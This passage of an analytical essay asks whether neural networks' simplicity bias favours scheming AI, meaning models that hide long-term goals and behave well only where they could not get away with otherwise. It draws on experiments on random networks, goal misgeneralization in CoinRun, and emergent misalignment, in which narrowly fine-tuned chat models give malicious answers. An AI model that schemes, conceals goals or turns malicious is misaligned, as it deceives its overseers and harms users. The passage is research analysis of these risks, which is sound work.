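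If the formula for P(r) holds for all the functions, including the vast majority that no sample could reach, the thousand most common ones together have only about 8% of the probability, and it takes about $10^{19}$ functions to make up half. So although the simplest functions are individually the most likely, a network with randomly set parameters would usually compute something else.

### From random networks to trained ones

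Developers usually train AI systems with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the error on batches of examples. Nobody builds these systems by setting the parameters at random, but random sampling is still relevant if SGD finds each function that fits the examples with a probability roughly proportional to that function's probability under random parameters.

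*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares two probabilities for several standard networks and datasets. The first is the probability that SGD, once it fits all the training examples, has arrived at a particular function. The second is the probability that a network with randomly chosen weights computes that function, given that it fits the examples. The two correlate well, and the same tiny fraction of functions accounts for most of the probability in both. The paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of the networks' preferences, although it has smaller effects of its own.

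Those smaller effects might matter for goals, because the dispute over pointers to goals is about a few dozen bits, and a correlation can hold across many orders of magnitude even if the estimate for a single function is off by ten bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that the agreement depends on how widely they spread the random parameters. The trained parameters varied much less than the random ones, and narrowing the random samples to match gave worse predictions of the networks' errors. They suggest that SGD may be biased towards better solutions than random sampling would find.

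Another weakness of the early experiments was that nobody could adjust the strength of the simplicity bias, so some other property of networks might have been responsible for their success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to adjust it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. In networks whose units use an S-shaped response called the hyperbolic tangent, a wider spread of initial parameters weakens the bias. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this a thousand times for each target function.

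| | Strong bias (narrow spread) | Weak bias (wide spread) | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability of all functions at each complexity | Nearly even | Far higher for complex functions | Far higher for complex functions |
| Errors on simple targets | Fewest | Many more | No better than guessing |
| Errors on very complex targets | Many | Many | No better than guessing |
| Most common result | Usually simpler than the target | Usually more complex than the target | Complex |

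Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average probability. That wasn't enough to offset the number of functions, which grows as $2^K$ with their complexity K. The strongly biased network gave each function a probability of about $2^{-K}$, which cancels this growth, so every level of complexity got a similar share of the total probability.

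A small change in the exponent makes a large difference. If the probability falls as $2^{-0.8K}$ instead, a function 100 bits more complex than another is $2^{80}$ times less likely, but there are $2^{100}$ times as many functions at its level of complexity. The more complex level therefore gets about a million times as much probability in total.

Training data then do much of the selecting. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs gets through m random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so its chance of being the final result is roughly proportional to

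$$P(f)\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about one chance in 850 of fitting them all. If it is also ten bits simpler than the target, it starts out 1,024 times as likely, so the two end up about equally likely. This explains why the strongly biased network, given so few examples, most often learned a function simpler than the target. More examples would rule out such a function, but not one that agrees with the target on every input that could come up in training.

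The evidence for image recognition is more indirect. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a mathematical approximation to very wide networks to estimate the probability of the labellings that 250 random networks gave to a thousand small photographs. Simpler labellings were again more probable. Mingard and colleagues couldn't calculate the full probabilities because their systems were too big. They instead trained networks on handwritten digits and on photographs, and found more errors when the initial parameters had a wider spread and when the networks had more layers. Both changes weaken the bias towards simplicity in these networks.

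They also couldn't make the simplicity bias much stronger than normal, and their theory is about why large networks generalise at all, rather than why some do better than others. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from preferences that the training method adds to this bias. That limits what we can learn from the experiments about the systems people worry about.

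### Overfitting as a test of counting

Belrose and Pope's parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is useful for comparing counting with weighting. Their network trains on 992 four-digit addition problems, and almost every function that fits those problems fails on new ones. Writing out one of these functions as a table of answers would take about 179 megabytes, of which the training answers determine less than two kilobytes. Yet in the experiment they cite, by Caballero and colleagues, the network learned to add.

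Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. They trained networks with an extra reward for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Their parameters were usually close to those of the networks that ordinary training finds. In the example that Belrose and Pope show, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while nearby poisoned networks stayed below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training practically never finds such functions, but a fairly simple change to the reward can override whatever preference normally steers training away from them.

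Weighting by description length explains the success with addition. Suppose a program that adds takes 200 bits, and the instruction "treat the following bits as a table of answers" takes 100. A random table agrees with all 992 training answers with probability

$$19{,}999^{-992} \approx 2^{-14{,}173}$$

All the tables that fit therefore weigh about $2^{-14{,}273}$ together, compared with $2^{-200}$ for the adding program. The number of tables doesn't increase their combined weight, because the weight of one instruction is divided among them.

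Hubinger had answered the parody by counting programs instead of functions, and he said that his own argument had always counted programs or parameter settings. One participant objected that Hubinger then shouldn't have said the "Christ" type has only one member, since a network can implement the same design in a vast number of ways (with the units within a layer reordered, for instance). Hubinger answered that he had been simplifying for a talk. He was happy to count over the actual parameters of neural networks, but thought that nobody understood them well enough to do it effectively.

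Randomly sampling small networks, with about 2,000 parameters, is this kind of count, and its results favour functions that generalise. Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same effect in larger networks by giving some of the training images random labels. The more labels they randomised, the less likely a random network was to fit them, by many orders of magnitude. A co-author of the post replied to Hubinger that the sampling uses the distribution from which engineers draw the starting parameters, so it isn't a counting argument and needs no principle of indifference. The disagreement is partly about what to call a counting argument. But the reply does imply that anyone who wants to count schemers has to say how much of the parameter space they occupy, which can't be worked out from the number of goals they might have.

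High accuracy on new addition problems is only weak evidence against schemers. For example, a network could learn the rule "add the numbers, but answer 0 whenever the first number is 7,777". There is a 91% chance that none of 992 random training problems has 7,777 as its first number, so the data usually can't exclude this rule. It gets 99.99% of all problems right and would pass almost any ordinary test. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, a simplicity prior makes the rule about a million times less likely than plain addition, though there are many possible exceptions and their weights add up. A schemer resembles this rule much more than it resembles a table of random answers, because it behaves well nearly everywhere.

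Carlsmith makes a related point in his reply to the post with a story about Bob, whose city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday, it seems reasonable to think he quite likely ate Chinese food. Then we learn that when Bob had a choice of a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and an escape room, he played golf. Counting the options would have misled us about his leisure, but this tells us little about his taste in food. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks that the failure of counting to predict overfitting tells us little about scheming, unless someone can name a property that training prefers and that schemers lack.

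Belrose and Pope suggest two properties of neural networks that could make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must switch its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could get away with something. Belrose and Pope also describe modern deep networks as collections of shallower ones, in which it would be hard to build the long chains of reasoning that scheming needs. Both properties can be measured, which makes this a better kind of argument than the one from overfitting. Their evidence is brief, though, and it is unclear how much either property would hinder scheming in a system that developers have specifically trained to carry out long chains of reasoning.

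### Coins, walls and mazes

Experiments on agents trained in video games bear more directly on goals. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), used a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

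More training of the same kind doesn't correct the goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up by another group, an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin on the right, also learned the wrong goal. Varying the position of the coin does help. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the levels, and the larger that share was, the less often the agent ignored the coin. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that randomising the coin's position in a couple of per cent of the levels was enough. If so, the bias towards running right was real but not very strong, because fairly little evidence overcame it.

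*Goal Misgeneralization (2022)* repeats the experiment but varies the coin's position during training only within the rightmost fifth of the level. After training, the agents collected the coin wherever it was. The training levels also fitted the goal "collect coins that are near the right end, and ignore all others", but the agents did not learn it. The LessWrong commenter took results of this kind as evidence against the idea that training could produce almost any goal. He argued that astronomically many strange goals fit the randomised levels, but that they all seem more complicated than wanting the coin.

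The test is easier than it looks, however, because the agent starts at the far left, so the coin is always to its right. An agent that runs right and grabs any coin it sees on the way would do as well as one that looks for the coin. Distinguishing the two would require starting the agent in the middle of the level with the coin behind it.

Of the original two goals, "go to the right end" seems simpler for a program that sees only the raw picture, because the program never has to recognise a coin. If the program gets a list of the objects in the level, "reach the coin" might be just as short, since both goals then refer to one entry in the list. In English the two phrases are about equally long. These experiments varied the position of the coin rather than the complexity of the goals, so we can't tell from them which of these formats the network resembles. Calling the learned goal simpler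 because the agent learned it would be the circular use of the word that Carlsmith warns against.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, a mouse in a maze may end up collecting gems when its makers wanted it to collect lines. An object has both a colour and a shape, and an agent that always gets its reward from the same object cannot tell which matters. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later studied this choice between colour and shape. It makes a cleaner comparison than the coin and the wall, because one can say in advance which option a simplicity bias would favour. A computer stores a picture as a grid of dots, with numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue in each. Checking for a colour can take as little as one number from one dot, while recognising a shape requires comparing several dots. A simplicity bias should therefore favour colour every time the agent is retrained from a new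 random start. If agents trained in the same way sometimes went by colour and sometimes by shape, the choice between goals of clearly different lengths would depend on chance.

### Narrow training that spreads

Betley and colleagues found by accident that a chat model trained on examples of insecure code can start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three copies of a model, one trained on harmful examples from medicine, one from finance and one from sport. Each copy answered 168 questions from other areas, eight times each. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sport model.

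At least two rules fit the medical examples, "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about medicine". The second adds a restriction, so it is longer in ordinary language, and the model seems to learn something closer to the first. This looks like the result with the coins, except that here the shorter rule is the dangerous one. But most of the answers outside medicine were still acceptable, so the model didn't learn the general rule exactly either.

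According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo, Turner, Nanda and colleagues argue that training favours the general solution because broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment that stays within the task. One of their measures of ease is the parameter norm, the overall size of the change that training makes to the model's parameters, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual changes. By this measure, general harmfulness is easier to induce if it takes a smaller change than a narrow version needs to fit the examples equally well.

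A norm can be turned into a description length. Suppose the changes to the parameters come from a bell curve with spread σ. A change Δ of norm ‖Δ‖ then costs, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2 \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

If the general solution has a norm of 10σ and the narrow one 12σ, they take about 72 and 104 bits to encode, a gap of 32 bits that favours the general solution by about four billion to one. If we double σ, the gap shrinks to eight bits, or about 250 to one. The general solution is still favoured, but the odds depend on σ, which is a choice of encoding. The norm also ignores how far the parameters can vary before a solution stops working. A small change that works only if every parameter is exactly right may be harder for training to find than a larger one that tolerates errors. And in many networks one can double the parameters of one layer and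 halve those of the next without changing the function, so the same behaviour can have different norms.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution in another way, by varying the learning schedule for one kind of narrow training. They hoped that some runs would fit the harmful examples and leave the model well behaved elsewhere. They found no strong runs that did better on broad alignment while fitting the examples about as well or better. This is consistent with the claim that the general solution is easier to reach. The failed search shows only that training doesn't easily end up at a narrow solution, not that none exists.

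How simple a behaviour is for a model may depend on what the model learned earlier. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests this in a toy world where every task can be done in a good or a bad way. The researchers varied how much of the bad variant the model saw in its first stage of training, from 32.5% to 100%, and then trained it to use the good way on every task. Finally, they trained the bad behaviour back in on a single task. When that task was hard, the bad behaviour spread more widely to other tasks if the model had seen more of it at the start. The spread, relative to the change on the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. When the task was easy, the ratio stayed between 0.27 and 0.31 whatever the mixture. A model that has already stored a way of behaving badly needs few extra bits to use it again. The library machine likewise gave the reverse of human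 values a short description because it had human values stored.

Li and colleagues doubt that there is a general solution of the kind the simplicity account needs. They trained six models on narrow harmful datasets, in twelve combinations, and tested them on 822 questions. They used the original models' internal activations to measure how far each question was from the training examples. After training, the models gave more malicious answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. The original models showed almost no such pattern. On this view, the training mostly changes behaviour on questions that the model already represents as similar to the examples, which is closer to a set of habits that spread to similar situations than to a new goal.

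Harmful examples written as computer code produced misalignment at a rate that was on average 52.5% lower than examples with the same content written as advice. The study also extracted the direction in a model's internal activations that separates misaligned from ordinary answers. Earlier work had suggested that models trained on different harmful data share such a direction.

| Model | Harmful training data compared | Similarity of the directions (1 = identical, 0 = unrelated) |
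|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, as advice and as code | 0.46 |

Removing the direction for insecure code from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. If all these models had learned one short rule such as "be harmful", one would expect more agreement among them.

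The distance result has limitations. The correlations are between averages over groups of up to 20 questions, and the headline figures come from the layer with the strongest correlation, although the pattern holds in many layers. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human scores. For three of the four datasets in the main analysis, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a malicious answer. Li and colleagues' finding is compatible with a simplicity bias, since a rule that applies to "questions like these" can be short if the model already groups them together. But the rule's simplicity then depends on how the model represents questions internally, so one can't judge it from the rule's wording.

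Others doubt how stable emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to details of the data. At first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier work in which the usual measure shifted substantially when different judges scored the same answers, and failed to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its own benchmark tests eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same type. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, and the parameter norm is one of several candidate explanations.

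### The length of a long-term goal

The simplicity argument for scheming depends on the description length of a long-term goal in a highly capable system, which none of these experiments measures. The seven-input networks compute functions but don't pursue goals. An agent in CoinRun has something like a goal, but that goal ends with the level. The language models gave malicious answers to single questions, which doesn't require a goal that extends beyond the conversation.

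These methods are also hard to extend to large models. Showing by random sampling that one function is 50 bits less likely than another would take at least $10^{15}$ samples, about 100,000 times as many as Valle Pérez and colleagues drew from a network with some 2,000 parameters. Random settings of a trillion parameters would almost never produce a system that can plan, so sampling couldn't be used to compare the goals of such systems. Parameter norms are easier to calculate for large models, but a comparison would require two versions of a capable system that behave equally well in training, one with the intended goal and one with a hidden long-term goal, and some evidence other than their behaviour about which is which. Researchers could train a model to have a hidden goal and measure how large a change that takes, but the change might be much larger or smaller than the one needed for a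 hidden goal that arose in training without being chosen by researchers.
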